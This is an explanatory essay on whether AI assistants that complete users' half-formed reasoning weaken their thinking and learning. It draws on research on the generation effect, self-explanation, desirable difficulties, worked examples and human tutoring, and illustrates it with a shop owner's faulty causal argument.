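# Do AI assistants that elaborate users' reasoning weaken the users' own thinking?

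## What it means for an assistant to elaborate a person's reasoning

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are programs that reply in ordinary language to whatever a person types. People ask them for answers, but also bring them unfinished reasoning, such as a guess about a cause, the start of an essay's argument, or a plan with a missing step. The assistant can then complete the reasoning for them. Researchers in psychology, education and medicine have asked when such help replaces thinking the person would otherwise have done, and what the person loses when it does.

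Suppose the owner of a small online shop writes to an assistant, "Sales fell after we changed the checkout page, so the change caused the fall." This reasoning has a gap, because something else could have caused the fall. To close the gap, someone has to notice it, think of other possible causes, work out what the shop's figures would look like under each explanation, look up the figures, and decide how sure to be.

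The assistant might complete the argument by writing that the new page probably makes buyers open an account and hides the delivery charge until the last screen, and that both put people off. It might then suggest comparing the share of abandoned baskets before and after the change, and showing the old page to half the visitors for two weeks. The owner still has to look up the figures, run the test and decide whether to believe the explanation. The reply also leaves out causes outside the page. The test would reveal such a cause indirectly if the old page sold no better than the new one, but an owner who skips the test has no sign that there were other causes to consider.

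Or the assistant might give a hint by suggesting that the owner check whether as many visitors reached the checkout page after the change as before. The owner still has to work out that if fewer did, the new page cannot have put off the visitors who never reached it. The owner then has to ask why fewer came.

Or the assistant might only ask what else changed that month. The owner then does nearly all the reasoning. They have to see why the question matters, remember that an advertising campaign ended or the school holidays began, and weigh that against the page. This reply is also the most likely to fail, because an owner can answer "nothing", close the window and gain nothing from it.

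### Elaboration and displacement

Elaboration is the steps, reasons, examples or conclusions that an assistant adds to reasoning a person has begun. The completed argument is all elaboration, the hint adds one step, and the question adds none, though it shows the owner where to look. *Who Thinks First?* (2026) includes a good inventory of elaboration in its instructions for an essay-writing assistant in a mode that leaves the argument to the writer. The assistant may teach general principles of argument, but it may not introduce claims, counterarguments, evidence, examples, analogies, mechanisms or conclusions about the essay's topic, or even point out a weakness that the writer has not mentioned. These rules would forbid the hint about visitor numbers, and they might forbid asking "what else changed?", since that reveals that other causes are worth considering. An assistant that followed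 them strictly might ask only why the owner blames the page.

Displacement is the narrower case in which an assistant does reasoning that the person would otherwise have done. In *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, Greengrass (2026) similarly argues that the trouble for doctors starts when AI repeatedly supplies work that the clinician "would otherwise perform". Without an assistant, one owner would have spent the evening with the order book and remembered the advertising campaign, while another would have switched the old page back on and gone to bed. If both receive the same completed argument, it displaces an evening's reasoning for the first owner and almost none for the second. A third owner might distrust the reply, check it line by line, and think harder than they would have with no assistant at all. The transcript could be identical in all three cases, so a transcript alone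 is not enough to tell whether displacement occurred.

Cognitive offloading, an older and broader idea, means using an outside aid to reduce the mental work a task requires. The standard definition, by the psychologists Evan Risko and Sam Gilbert, refers to physical actions that lower a task's demands. Florean, Stragà and colleagues (2026), in *Get the unbalance right*, give the examples of counting on the fingers, tilting the head to read rotated text and writing a note. The shop owner who lets a spreadsheet add up the month's sales offloads the arithmetic but loses nothing needed to work out the cause. Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Against Deskilling*, hold that offloading does no harm in itself, and that its effect on a skill depends on which part of the work goes to the aid. They contrast a student who asks how to approach a problem with one who asks for the complete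 answer and so misses most of the practice.

That contrast doesn't fit the shop owner well, because the owner stated a conclusion without asking for an approach or an answer, and the assistant volunteered the rest. Offloading research mostly studies cases where people choose to offload their thinking, but an assistant can elaborate without being asked.

*Outsourcing cognition* instead classifies offloading as assistive, substitutive or disruptive. A reminder that leaves the user in charge is assistive, a ready answer that shifts the effort to the system is substitutive, and chronic reliance that wears away recall and self-monitoring is disruptive. The boundary between assistive and substitutive offloading is close to the boundary of displacement. However, the disruptive category is defined by the damage that a study would have to show.

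### Scaffolding

The hint and the question are both attempts at scaffolding, which in its broad modern sense is guidance that goes beyond right-or-wrong feedback and leaves part of the work to the learner. The term was originally more specific. Pea (2004), in *The Social and Technological Dimensions of Scaffolding and Related Theoretical Concepts*, traces it to a 1976 article by David Wood, Jerome Bruner and Gail Ross about a tutor helping a child build a wooden pyramid. The tutor's help let the child do what "would be beyond his unassisted efforts", and the tutor kept judging what the child could manage and adjusting the help to match. Pea counts support as scaffolding only if it fades as the learner improves. He classes permanent support as "distributed intelligence", in which people and tools accomplish something together and nobody expects the person to manage alone.

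Scaffolding in the original sense helps people do work they could not yet do alone, whereas displacement replaces work they would have done. To tell which one a reply provides in the checkout case, we need to know what the owner could and would have done without it. By Pea's test, an assistant that gives an equally good hint every month for five years, without adjusting as the owner improves, is not scaffolding, however little each hint gives away. But Pea did not think support should always fade, and thought it fair to ask why it should when a tool will always be available, since nobody asks scientists to give up their statistical software.

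How much to say and how much to hold back is an old problem for teachers, which educational psychologists call the assistance dilemma.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

People who worry that AI weakens thinking may mean that a person thinks less during the task, learns less from it, or loses an ability over time. These are different claims, because someone can think less about a sum and still learn as much about causes, or learn less from one conversation without losing anything they already knew.

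Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, uses separate symbols for the output, the mental work and the person's ability. Y is the immediate output, here the owner's finished explanation of the fall in sales. A is the allocation of mental work, meaning which parts of the planning, generating, monitoring, checking and correcting the person does. K₀ and K₁ are what the person can do without the tool before and after a period of use, and the change is ΔK = K₁ − K₀. Assisted performance is how well someone does a task while the assistant is available. Unaided performance is how well they do a comparable task without it, and K can be inferred only from unaided performance.

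**Thinking less during the task** is a claim about A. To test it, a researcher needs a record of people's thinking as it happens and a similar group working without the assistant for comparison. One method is to have people talk while they work. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) analyses what participants said aloud as they reviewed AI-written plans and drafts, with prompts designed to make them stop and reason. Another method is to code conversation logs for who performed each part of the work, which Fan would allow only after checking the coding against human judges. Both methods miss some of the thinking, because people do not voice every thought and a log does not record the hour an owner spends with the order book after reading the reply.

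The assistant's design can't replace such a record because, as Fan points out, a person can use hints passively, and a system that gives answers can prompt active checking. The finished work can't replace it either. The shop owner's neat page on abandoned baskets might be the result of an evening's thought or ten seconds of copying. Greengrass notes that, in medicine, two consultations can end in the same decision but leave very different amounts of the reasoning to the doctor.

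**Learning less from the task** means that the person's gain, ΔK, is smaller than it would have been without the assistant. Suppose, with invented numbers, that owners take a ten-point test on judging causes. Those who used an assistant go from 4 to 6, while similar owners who worked alone go from 4 to 8. The assistant's users learned less, even though their scores improved.

Researchers have to measure people's own thinking after the assistant is removed. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), the experimenters removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone the same three fraction problems to solve alone. They also counted how often people skipped a problem, as a measure of willingness to try. This is useful because a low unaided score can reflect a lack of effort as well as a lack of knowledge. The paper treats skipping as independent of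 ability, which seems too strong, since people also skip problems they cannot solve. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), which used logic puzzles, tested people without assistance both before and after the phase with AI. Without the first test, a researcher could conclude that the help lowered people's scores when in fact weaker people had asked for more of it.

The timing and content of a test matter too. *Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015) defines learning as a relatively permanent change that supports retention and transfer, and performance as what an observer can measure during or just after practice. A test five minutes later on a near copy of the task isn't enough to show learning. A better test would come some weeks later, when returns rise after the shop owner switches couriers. It would check whether the owner blames the new courier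 at once or asks what else happened.

Better finished work cannot settle this claim because the work includes whatever the assistant contributed. In *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development*, Macnamara, Berber and colleagues (2024) describe how learners with a good assistant might improve quickly and overtake those without one, yet the limits on what they had learned could stay hidden until they lost access to it.

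**Losing ability over time**, or deskilling, is a claim that ΔK is negative in someone who already had the skill. *Deskilling dilemma* (El Tarhouny and Farghaly, 2026) gives both this sense and an older one, in which a job comes to need less skill, but a job can become easier without anyone who does it becoming less able. An experienced owner who falls from 8 to 5 on the invented test, while comparable owners who kept reasoning for themselves stay at 8, has been deskilled in the personal sense. Showing this takes repeated unaided tests over months or years, and a comparison group, because people forget things for many reasons. One bad score just after an assistant becomes unavailable could be due to surprise or irritation.

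A person may also never acquire the skill. BMJ's *Don't let AI steal your first thought* (2026) calls this "never-skilling" and compares it to learning to drive with the autopilot always on. Deskilling is easier to detect because, as *AI as Teammate* (2026) observes, scores drop on assessments that used to show competence. A person who never had the skill has no earlier score to drop from, so only a comparison with people who learned without the assistant would reveal the shortfall. The same person can be exposed to both, such as a shopkeeper who is an expert on stock but a beginner at reading web traffic. Greengrass adds mis-skilling, where the person absorbs the assistant's mistakes. For example, after a run of confident replies, a shop owner may believe that page design causes every dip in sales.

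Finished work is the least informative evidence of lost ability, because it can stay excellent as long as the assistant is there. Macnamara and colleagues describe a surgeon whose assisted operations keep succeeding and who therefore has no reason to suspect any loss of skill. The surgeon still operates every week, and only the parts of the job that the assistant has taken over go unpracticed.

Most of this vocabulary was developed for assistants that give answers, such as a likely diagnosis or the solution to a fraction problem. The essay assistant in *Who Thinks First?* is unusual because it works on the user's own argument. The definitions apply fairly easily to elaboration, but findings about assistants that give answers may not apply.

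### Learning, and judging what the assistant produces

It matters whether people still learning a skill do their own reasoning, because that is much of how they learn it. For people who already have the skill, one might ask, as Pea does, why they should keep up an ability that a tool supplies on demand. Macnamara and colleagues accept that if assistants became close to perfect at some task, keeping up the human skill might be unnecessary. They doubt that assistants will become that good at medicine, since new diseases and unusual patients keep turning up.

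The shop owner who receives the completed argument must also judge whether the assistant is right that account registration is the problem. The main way to do that is to think of rival explanations, which is the step the assistant skipped. An owner who seldom practises that step is less able to notice that it is missing. A persuasive rationale does not solve this problem because, as Greengrass argues, a generated explanation also needs checking. BMJ makes the same connection for junior doctors, whose oversight of AI becomes fragile if their own reasoning is underdeveloped. *Identification and control of potential occupational safety and health hazards*, a review of AI at work, warns that people with weakened skills may not be ready to step in when a system fails.

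The immediate danger is over-reliance, which means following an assistant when it is wrong and doing worse than one would have done alone. Macnamara and colleagues distinguish over-reliance, which ends when the assistant is removed, from skill loss, which persists. But the two can reinforce each other, because a person whose own judgment has weakened is less able to challenge a wrong answer. This matters for amplified oversight, in which AI helps people judge AI output that they could not judge well alone, because it still relies on the person to contribute some judgment.

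## Theories of when given explanations help and when they replace thinking

The shop owner might learn more from a completed argument about the checkout page than from an evening with the order book, or might learn less. Psychologists have theories that would explain either result. Some theories hold that people learn mostly from what they produce for themselves, so a finished explanation deprives them of practice. Others hold that beginners struggle to solve a hard problem and learn from it at the same time, so they need a finished explanation first. Most of the experiments behind these theories did not involve AI assistants. They compared people who received an answer or explanation with people who had to work it out, so they apply most directly to assistants that give answers, and only by analogy to assistants that elaborate users' reasoning.

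### Producing an answer and reading one

People tend to remember information better when they produce it than when they read it. Psychologists call this the generation effect, which Norman Slamecka and Peter Graf described in 1978. *Investigating a mental effort explanation of the generation effect using pupillometry* (Grudzien and Unsworth, 2025) reports five experiments in which people remembered words better after producing them from a cue and a rule. In a typical task of this kind, one person is asked for opposites, sees "hot" and the letter "c", and produces "cold", while another person reads both words.

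*Undesirable Difficulty Effects in the Learning of High-Element Interactivity Materials* (Chen, Castro-Alonso and colleagues, 2018) cites a meta-analysis of 86 studies that found an average advantage of 0.40 standard deviations for producing words over reading them. The advantage was 0.50 when the same people produced some words and read others, but only 0.28 when one group produced and another read. One explanation is that people who do both focus on the words they have to produce and neglect the ones they only read. If that also holds for arguments, a user who writes half an argument and reads the assistant's half may remember the assistant's half especially badly.

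Psychologists still disagree about why people remember a word better when they produce it than when they read it. On one account, a person who has to produce a word searches memory for related meanings, and the search leaves connections that later help them find the word again. That would explain why the effect appears with words and numbers but not with nonsense words, as *From Thought to Senses* reports. Effort seems to matter too. Grudzien and Unsworth had people learn pairs of words and measured their pupils, which widen with mental effort. The pupils widened more when people had to produce a word than when they read it, and the extra effort accounted for part of the memory advantage.

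Checking a supplied answer also takes thought, but people may remember the answer less well than if they had produced it themselves. In an experiment by McFarland and colleagues that Grudzien and Unsworth describe, some people produced a word to fit a sentence and others judged whether a supplied word fitted. The people who produced the words remembered more of them. By analogy, an owner who thinks of the advertising campaign unprompted should be more likely to think of advertising next time than an owner who reads about it in a reply and agrees that it fits. But the experiment tested memory for words, and the owner also needs to know how to look for a cause.

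### Explaining things to oneself

Self-explanation means working out for oneself the reasons behind a step, fact or solution. The psychologist Michelene Chi and colleagues named it in 1989, after comparing students who learned a lot from worked physics examples with students who learned little. According to *A Model of Self-Explanation*, the good learners commented more on when to take an action, how it served the goal, what followed from it and what the mathematics meant.

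Self-explanation could help in two ways. The first is inference, in which the learner notices that an example leaves out a reason, works it out from what they already know, and then has a rule to use on other problems. The second is repair, in which the learner tries to explain the material, finds that it conflicts with something they believe, and revises the belief.

*The ICAP Framework* (Chi and Wylie, 2014) describes a case from earlier research that shows why repair matters. A student who had read about blood clotting explained correctly that platelets form a scab over a cut. When the researcher asked for the student's own theory, the student said that the cut vessel dies and the heart stops sending blood to it until it heals. The student had stored the textbook explanation alongside the old belief without connecting the two.

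When an assistant completes the argument, the shop owner has fewer reasons to work out for themselves, and a mistaken belief may go uncorrected. If the owner thinks that whatever changed just before sales fell must have caused the fall, a reply about delivery charges and forced registration gives them no reason to doubt that. Asking why they blame the page could reveal this belief.

Self-explanation doesn't always help. In one of Wylie's studies, students learning when to use "a" and "the" in English learned no more when they also selected the rule behind each choice. Chi and Wylie suggest the rules are too arbitrary to reason out, although selecting a rule from a menu may also involve too little explaining to help. If they are right about the rules, someone who asks an assistant to correct their use of "a" and "the" loses little by not explaining each choice.

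### Four ways of engaging with an explanation

Chi and Wylie sort what learners do with material into four modes and predict that learning increases from passive to active to constructive to interactive. The last column applies this ranking to the shop owner.

| Mode | What the learner does | Proposed change in knowledge | The owner with a completed argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | Reads or listens | Stores the information in isolation | Reads the reply |
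| Active | Copies, underlines or repeats | Connects it with existing knowledge | Copies the two suggested causes into a note |
| Constructive | Adds ideas that the material does not contain | Infers something new | Works out what the figures would look like if advertising were the cause |
| Interactive | Trades such ideas with a partner | Also builds on the partner's inferences | Mentions the campaign and debates with the assistant how to test it |

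The partner can be a computer if it responds to what the learner says, so a conversation with an elaborating assistant could fall in the most productive mode. But both partners have to contribute ideas and take turns often. Chi and Wylie describe conversations in which one partner supplies most of the substance while the other says "uh-huh", and the speaker may learn more than the listener. When an owner types "makes sense, go on", the assistant is the speaker, so the owner misses any extra learning that comes from speaking.

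Roelle, Müller and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Instructional Explanations*, tested the step from active to constructive using something similar to elaboration. German eighth-graders read twelve short explanations about atoms. In one group, each explanation ended with a conclusion, for example that argon and calcium can have nearly the same mass number because argon's extra neutrons make up for its missing protons. These students wrote down their thoughts. In another group, each explanation left out the conclusion, and the students had to answer a question that required it.

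The students who worked out the conclusions scored 2.80 on a six-point scale of understanding, against 2.07 for those who read them, although both groups spent about 44 minutes on the material. They scored higher even though they reached only 9.4 of the 12 conclusions on average and made about four errors each, compared with about one in the other group. Roelle and colleagues estimated that the inferences raised scores by 0.78 points and the errors lowered them by 0.17. With weaker students or harder material, the errors could outweigh the inferences.

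Two other groups also had to work out the conclusions, but received an extra explanation whenever they got a follow-up question wrong or found it hard. Students who then had to write what they had changed in their understanding averaged 3.41, while those who were only asked for their thoughts averaged 2.80, no better than students who got no extra explanation. In a second experiment, with forty older students learning genetics, extra explanations again helped when students had to say what they had revised. This suggests that an assistant's elaboration could add to learning if it comes after the user's own attempt and the user then corrects that attempt. The groups were small, the first experiment lasted only about three hours including the test, and the explanations started from the textbook's reasoning rather than the students' own.

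Like chat logs, the ranking relies on visible behavior, and Chi and Wylie accept that someone who only appears to be reading may be thinking hard. The four modes are also broad. In one study they discuss, pairs of sixth-graders who invented a method for predicting where projectiles land learned more than pairs who compared the same trajectories, though both activities count as interactive. The comparing pairs mostly listed speed, height and distance one at a time, while the inventing pairs had to connect them. So whatever an assistant makes the user contribute has to exercise the reasoning the user needs to learn.

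### Difficulties that help later

The psychologist Robert Bjork coined the term "desirable difficulties" in 1994 for conditions that slow practice but improve lasting learning. Bjork and Bjork (2023), in *Introducing Desirable Difficulties into Practice and Instruction*, sum up the idea as "making things hard on yourself, but in a good way". Examples are spreading practice out, mixing topics, and testing oneself instead of rereading.

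The explanation depends on the difference between a memory's retrieval strength, which is how easily it comes to mind now, and its storage strength, which is how well it is established. Bjork and Linn (2006) describe storage strength as how well a memory is connected with related ones. Something a person has just read has high retrieval strength even if its storage strength is low. Retrieval strength falls with disuse, and falls faster when storage strength is low. Recalling something after it has become harder to retrieve builds more storage strength than repeating it while it is still fresh. Easy study can therefore produce a misleading boost at the end of a session, as Psychology in Action's *Desirable Difficulties in the Classroom* describes it.

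On this theory, the shop owner could repeat the assistant's argument that afternoon but forget most of it by the time returns start to rise. The generation effect fits the theory, because *Generation and the subjective feeling of “aha!” are independently related to learning* reports that the advantage of producing an answer grows with the delay before the test.

A difficulty is desirable only if the learner has the knowledge to overcome it. For example, an owner who has never heard of comparing two versions of a page gains little from spending an evening trying and failing to come up with the idea.

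### When a worked example teaches more

Cognitive load theory, which the psychologist John Sweller developed in the 1980s, starts from the limits of working memory, which can hold only a small amount of new information at once. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with the equation 2x + 5 = 3. A beginner has to keep track of a dozen or more symbols and relations together, while an expert recognises the equation and its solution as a single familiar item and has room to think about something else.

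A beginner solving a problem has to remember the goal, compare it with the current state, try moves and keep track of which failed. This can use up the working memory they need to notice the general method, so they may reach the answer without learning how to solve the next problem. A worked example shows every step, so the student doesn't have to search for the solution. Sweller and Graham Cooper found in 1985 that algebra students who studied worked examples did better than students who spent the time solving problems.

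Chen and colleagues review later experiments with similar results. Primary school pupils learned to read a bus timetable better by studying two worked examples than by studying one and then solving a problem. People learning to find faults in electrical circuits did equally well with both methods on an immediate test, but those who had studied only examples did better on a delayed one. The theory of desirable difficulties does not easily explain the delayed result, since it predicts that the benefits of extra difficulty should appear after a delay.

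The advantage of worked examples can reverse as people become more skilled, which psychologists call the expertise reversal effect. In a geometry experiment that Chen and colleagues describe, beginners learned formulae better by generating them, but learned to use the formulae in problems better from worked examples. More expert learners did better on both tasks by generating the answers themselves. Cognitive load theorists say this happens because an expert who reads an example has to reconcile it with a method they already know, which takes effort and teaches them nothing new.

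Most of this evidence comes from mathematics and technical subjects, where problems have definite solutions. Nievelstein and colleagues found in 2013 that worked examples helped both beginning and advanced law students reason about legal cases. Legal reasoning is closer to the shop owner's problem, and the finding suggests that people may benefit from examples for longer when a task has no fixed procedure. The theory is also hard to apply in advance because the load depends on what each learner already knows, which researchers have to estimate.

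A completed argument could serve as a worked example for an owner who has never weighed two explanations against each other. But in the experiments, the examples were correct and people studied them to learn. The shop owner wants sales to recover and may skip to the recommendation. The assistant's argument is also a poor example, because an owner who learned the method from it would learn to ignore causes outside the page.

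### The assistance dilemma

Ken Koedinger and Vincent Aleven, who study tutoring software at Carnegie Mellon University, called the choice between giving and withholding information the assistance dilemma in 2007. Giving information saves time, prevents errors and supplies things the student could not have discovered, but it also takes away a chance to practise, and the student may not think about what they read. Withholding it gives the student practice, but they may get stuck, learn a mistake or give up.

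Koedinger and Aleven did not think existing theories could settle the matter, because the theories were too imprecise about how much help to give and when. In a later paper with colleagues, Koedinger suggested that learning rises and then falls as assistance increases. The best amount depends on the learner and the material. The question, the hint and the completed argument from the checkout case are three points on such a curve. A beginner might learn most from the completed argument, while someone who has investigated a dozen dips in sales might learn most from the question.

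Differences in learners' prior knowledge reconcile much of the evidence. Learners tend to learn more from producing their own explanation when they know enough to succeed, and more from studying a given one when they don't. Chi argued from experiments with human tutors that tutors help largely by prompting students to construct knowledge. A good prompt also gives students something to build on. An AI assistant has to judge how much the user knows from very little information. Tutoring software can estimate a student's knowledge from a long record of steps, but a message like "sales fell after we changed the checkout page" could come from a beginner or from an expert in a hurry.

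### Why a clear explanation can mislead its reader

Users may not notice when they aren't learning, so they may not correct for this by asking for less help. Bjork and Bjork warn that learners hold beliefs and illusions that lead them to misjudge their own learning.

People judge their understanding partly by how easy an explanation is to follow. A fluent explanation gives readers no reason to stop, so they take the ease as a sign that they understand and move on without trying to reproduce the reasoning. Shana Carpenter and colleagues showed part of this in 2013 with two videos of the same lecturer giving the same short explanation, once fluently and once while hesitating and reading from notes. Students who saw the fluent version expected to remember more, but they didn't.

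Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil found in 2002 that people overrate how well they understand everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets. People lowered their ratings after trying to write a step-by-step explanation. Looking up explanations seems to make the overrating worse. In 2015 Matthew Fisher and colleagues found that people who had searched the internet for explanations became more confident that they could explain unrelated subjects without looking them up.

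An elaborating assistant gives users fluent text but no reason to explain anything themselves. The illusion of understanding might be stronger than with an assistant that gives answers, because the reply starts from the user's own claim, and the user may come to think of the added steps as their own. None of these experiments tested that, but they do suggest that users could check their understanding by closing the window and trying to write out the argument from memory.

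### The case for letting the tool do it

Everything so far assumes that the owner should be able to reason about sales without help, which many people would dispute. In their 2016 review of cognitive offloading, Evan Risko and Sam Gilbert describe people as choosing between their own minds and an outside aid based on how well they expect to do and how much effort each would take. Offloading can also free up mental capacity for other things. Benjamin Storm and Sean Stone reported in 2015 that people who saved one computer file before studying a second remembered more of the second. By the same logic, an owner who leaves the checkout page to an assistant may think better about suppliers.

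In 1998, the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to know in a notebook. When Otto wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address in his notebook, while another visitor, Inga, remembers it. They argued that the notebook is part of Otto's mind, much as Inga's memory is part of hers, because he always has it, consults it easily and trusts what it contains. If an AI assistant could be part of a person's mind in this way, testing the person without it would measure only part of their mind, like testing Inga without some of her memory.

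Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa answered Clark and Chalmers by arguing that a tool can be closely involved in someone's thinking without being part of it. An assistant's elaboration also differs from Otto's notebook in a way that matters even if Clark and Chalmers are right. Otto wrote the notebook and had already accepted its contents, whereas the shop owner has never considered the steps the assistant adds, some of which may be wrong. An owner who trusts those steps as readily as Otto trusts his notes risks over-reliance. Writing about generative AI in 2025, Clark still defended the extended mind but stressed that people need to learn what to trust and when.

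The claim that offloading is rational also depends on people choosing well. Gilbert and colleagues found in 2020 that people in memory tasks used reminders more often than they should have, even when it cost them money, and linked this to low confidence in their own memories. Choosing well is even harder with an assistant, because the user feels the saved effort at once and discovers any loss of skill much later.

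Offloading reasoning is sensible for work that users will always have help with and do not need to check, so these replies do not show that users should always reason alone. Whether offloading is sensible depends largely on how often users will have to think without the assistant and how much is at stake when they do.

### A toy calculation

The numbers here are invented. Suppose a person gets 70% of some kind of task right without an assistant. With the assistant they get 90% right, but after relying on it for a while they get only 60% right when it is unavailable. Let u be the share of tasks that they do unaided. If all tasks matter equally, their overall accuracy with the assistant in their life is

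90(1 − u) + 60u = 90 − 30u

per cent, compared with 70% if they had never used it. The assistant pays as long as 90 − 30u is greater than 70, which means as long as u is below two thirds. Someone who works unaided on 20 tasks in 100 gets 84 right instead of 70. Someone who works unaided on 80 gets 66 right, and would have done better without the assistant.

If each unaided task matters five times as much as an assisted one, perhaps because people tend to be without help in emergencies, the gain on assisted tasks is 20(1 − u) and the weighted loss on unaided tasks is 5 × 10u. The assistant then does more good than harm only if 20(1 − u) is greater than 50u, which means u must be below two sevenths, or about 29%. More generally, if assistance adds g points, reliance lowers unaided performance by l points and unaided tasks carry a weight of w, the assistant is a net benefit when u is below g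 / (g + wl).

The model is most misleading for learners, because it assumes that a person who never used the assistant would stay at 70%. Suppose practice would have taken them to 80%. The assistant then adds only 10 points and reliance takes away 20, so with equal weights the break-even share falls from two thirds to one third. The model also treats assisted accuracy as fixed. But if a person who reasons less well alone also catches fewer of the assistant's mistakes, assisted accuracy might slip from 90% to 80%, which would lower the break-even share to one half in the original case.

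The model also leaves out time. Assistance may save hours that people can spend on something else, and a skill may keep declining or recover with a little practice. People who lose confidence or skill may also choose to do fewer tasks unaided, so the assistant's calculated benefit would grow as they became more dependent on it. The model also doesn't count changes in people's willingness to keep trying, or any value in understanding something for its own sake. Most importantly, the ten-point loss is an assumption, and only experiments can show whether a real assistant causes such a loss and how large it is.

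## Experiments with human and computer tutors

Psychologists began studying how much a tutor should explain decades before AI assistants could elaborate a user's reasoning. Their experiments measure how much students learn when a tutor explains something and when students have to explain it themselves, but not whether people lose skills they already had. In most, the tutor knows the right answer and either gives it or withholds it, so these experiments are better evidence about assistants that give answers than about those that elaborate users' reasoning. In some, the tutor builds on an answer the student has already attempted, which is closer to elaboration.

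### Prompting students to explain

Chi and colleagues named self-explanation in a 1989 study of only eight students, who thought aloud while studying worked examples from a mechanics textbook. The four who did best on later problems scored 82% and had explained something to themselves about 15 times per example. The other four scored 46% and had done so about three times per example. Explaining may have helped the better students learn, or they may have explained more because they were already good at physics.

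*Learning from human tutoring* (Chi, Siler and colleagues, 2001) describes a 1994 follow-up in which an experimenter prompted fourteen students to explain a passage about blood circulation as they read it, asking something like "What else does it mean to you?" after each sentence. Ten others read the passage twice without prompts. The prompted students did better on the test by 0.37 standard deviations, and the gap was wider on the harder questions. The prompts contained no information about blood, so the students must have gained from their own explanations or from the extra time explaining took.

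In a 2018 meta-analysis of 69 comparisons, Kiran Bisra and colleagues found that students prompted to explain scored an average of 0.55 standard deviations higher than comparison groups, which would lift a student from the middle of a class to about the 71st percentile. But some of the comparison groups, like the ten students who reread the passage, got no extra explanation. The advantage was smaller when the comparison group received a ready-made explanation, which is the more relevant comparison for an AI assistant.

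### A tutor who improves the student's answer

In 1995 Arthur Graesser, Natalie Person and Joseph Magliano reported that tutoring sessions tend to follow five steps, known as the tutoring frame:

1. The tutor asks a question.
2. The student tries to answer it.
3. The tutor indicates whether the answer is right.
4. The tutor and the student improve the answer together, often over five to ten turns.
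5. The tutor asks whether the student understands.

Classroom teachers usually stop after step 3. Step 4 is the closest precedent for an assistant that elaborates a user's reasoning, because the tutor starts from what the student has just said. For example, a tutor in Chi and colleagues' recordings hinted that a student's answer about circulation was "kind of leaving out the lungs".

In *Constructing Self-Explanations and Scaffolded Explanations in Tutoring* (1996), Chi argues that step 4 works by getting the student to explain. A hint calls for a substantive reply, but a student can respond to a long explanation with just "okay". Talking may matter more than having a partner. Chi cites a 1992 experiment by Stephanie Teasley in which nine- and ten-year-olds had to work out what a mystery key did in a simulated spaceship. Children who talked as they worked did better than children who kept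 quiet, and those who talked alone did about as well as those who talked with a partner.

Tutors often explain at length anyway, and they don't always explain what the student needs. Chi analysed one physics student's sessions and found seven misconceptions, but the tutoring corrected only two. On one problem the student showed confusion six times, and five times the tutor ignored it and continued with a planned explanation of something else. Asking students whether they understand (step 5) rarely reveals such failures, because students usually say yes and, as Chi points out, generally don't know whether they do.

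The shop owner's message about the checkout page resembles step 2, and the assistant's completed argument resembles step 4 done in a single turn. A student working with a tutor supplies part of the improvement, whereas the owner adds nothing more unless they write back. Tutors also sometimes do the student's reasoning. Chi and colleagues' list of scaffolding moves includes completing a student's step and giving the right answer without mentioning the student's error. But a tutor who does this knows the right answer, while the assistant is guessing about the shop.

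### Tutors who stopped explaining

In the first of their two studies from 2001, Chi and colleagues recruited 11 university students who knew about the circulatory system but had no training as tutors. Each taught one eighth-grader from an 86-sentence text for just under two hours, in whatever way they liked. The tutors made 621 statements per session on average, while the eighth-graders made 206. More than half of the tutors' statements were explanations, and few of these answered a question, since the eighth-graders asked only about 14 questions per session. The eighth-graders responded to about half of the explanations with something like "uh-huh".

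Students who heard more explanations did better on easier questions about the text, but not on harder ones. Students who did better on the harder questions tended to comment more, without being asked, on whether they understood. These correlations are weak evidence because they come from only 11 students.

A week later, the same tutors taught 11 other students. This time, the researchers told them to ask open questions instead of giving explanations or feedback. Explanations fell from 327 statements per session to 7, and feedback from 94 to 44, while the students' statements rose from 206 to 375. The tutors soon went beyond the general prompts the researchers had suggested, and nearly three quarters of their prompts referred to the subject matter, such as asking what a student thought a septum was. The table gives the share of test questions each group answered correctly.

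| What the question required | Tutors explained freely | Tutors held back |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a fact stated in the text | 64% | 65% |
| Combining several sentences | 45% | 46% |
| A correct picture of the whole system | 35% | 33% |
| Applying the material to everyday health | 31% | 41% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. Students whose tutors held back learned as much as the others, which is evidence against both the idea that students need a tutor's explanations and the idea that explanations stop them from learning. However, each group had only 11 students, so the comparison could have missed a moderate difference in either direction.

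The explanations did teach the students something. In the first study, nine tutors had happened to give away the answers to some test questions, and their students earned 75% of the points on those questions. The same tutors' students in the second study earned 44%. Since the two groups did equally well overall, the students whose tutors held back must have done better on the other questions. So it is better to tell someone a particular conclusion if that is all they need, but they may gain as much from working things out if they will face unanticipated questions.

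Withholding explanations also made students depend more on their own reading. Students with higher reading scores then did much better on every kind of question, with correlations between 0.65 and 0.86, whereas reading ability had no reliable effect when tutors explained freely. The students had a text that explained the subject correctly. The shop owner has no such text about last month's sales, so an assistant that only asked questions would leave the owner with less support than these students had.

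### Getting stuck first

Another approach is to look for the moments in a tutoring session when learning happens. In *Why Do Only Some Events Cause Learning During Human Tutoring?* (2003), VanLehn, Siler and colleagues analyzed about 125 hours of recordings in which two experienced tutors helped 42 university students solve five physics problems. The students took the same test before and after the tutoring. The researchers picked out principles that a student had missed on the first test and examined what happened when these came up during tutoring.

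Learning was uncommon unless the student had reached an impasse, meaning they had made an error, got stuck, or taken the right step while expressing doubt. Students learned the principle in 33 of 62 cases after an impasse. They learned it in 3 of 14 cases when the tutor took the step before they had a chance to try, and in 2 of 19 when they took the step correctly and showed no doubt.

The figure for the confident students looks odd, because they got the step right. Most of them were working on a problem about two blocks sliding down a slope together, which is easier if the student treats the pair as a single object. Students had to find the acceleration of "the two-block system", and that wording gave the idea away. Of the 19 students who did not learn this principle, 16 had chosen correctly without hesitating. All six who learned it had made a mistake or expressed doubt. It seems a student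 can follow a cue to the right step without noticing that there was anything to learn.

A completed argument could have the same effect on the shop owner. The owner stated a cause confidently and was not stuck. The assistant filled the gap in the owner's reasoning before the owner knew there was one. The same reply might have taught the owner more if the owner had first looked at the figures and found that they did not fit the stated cause.

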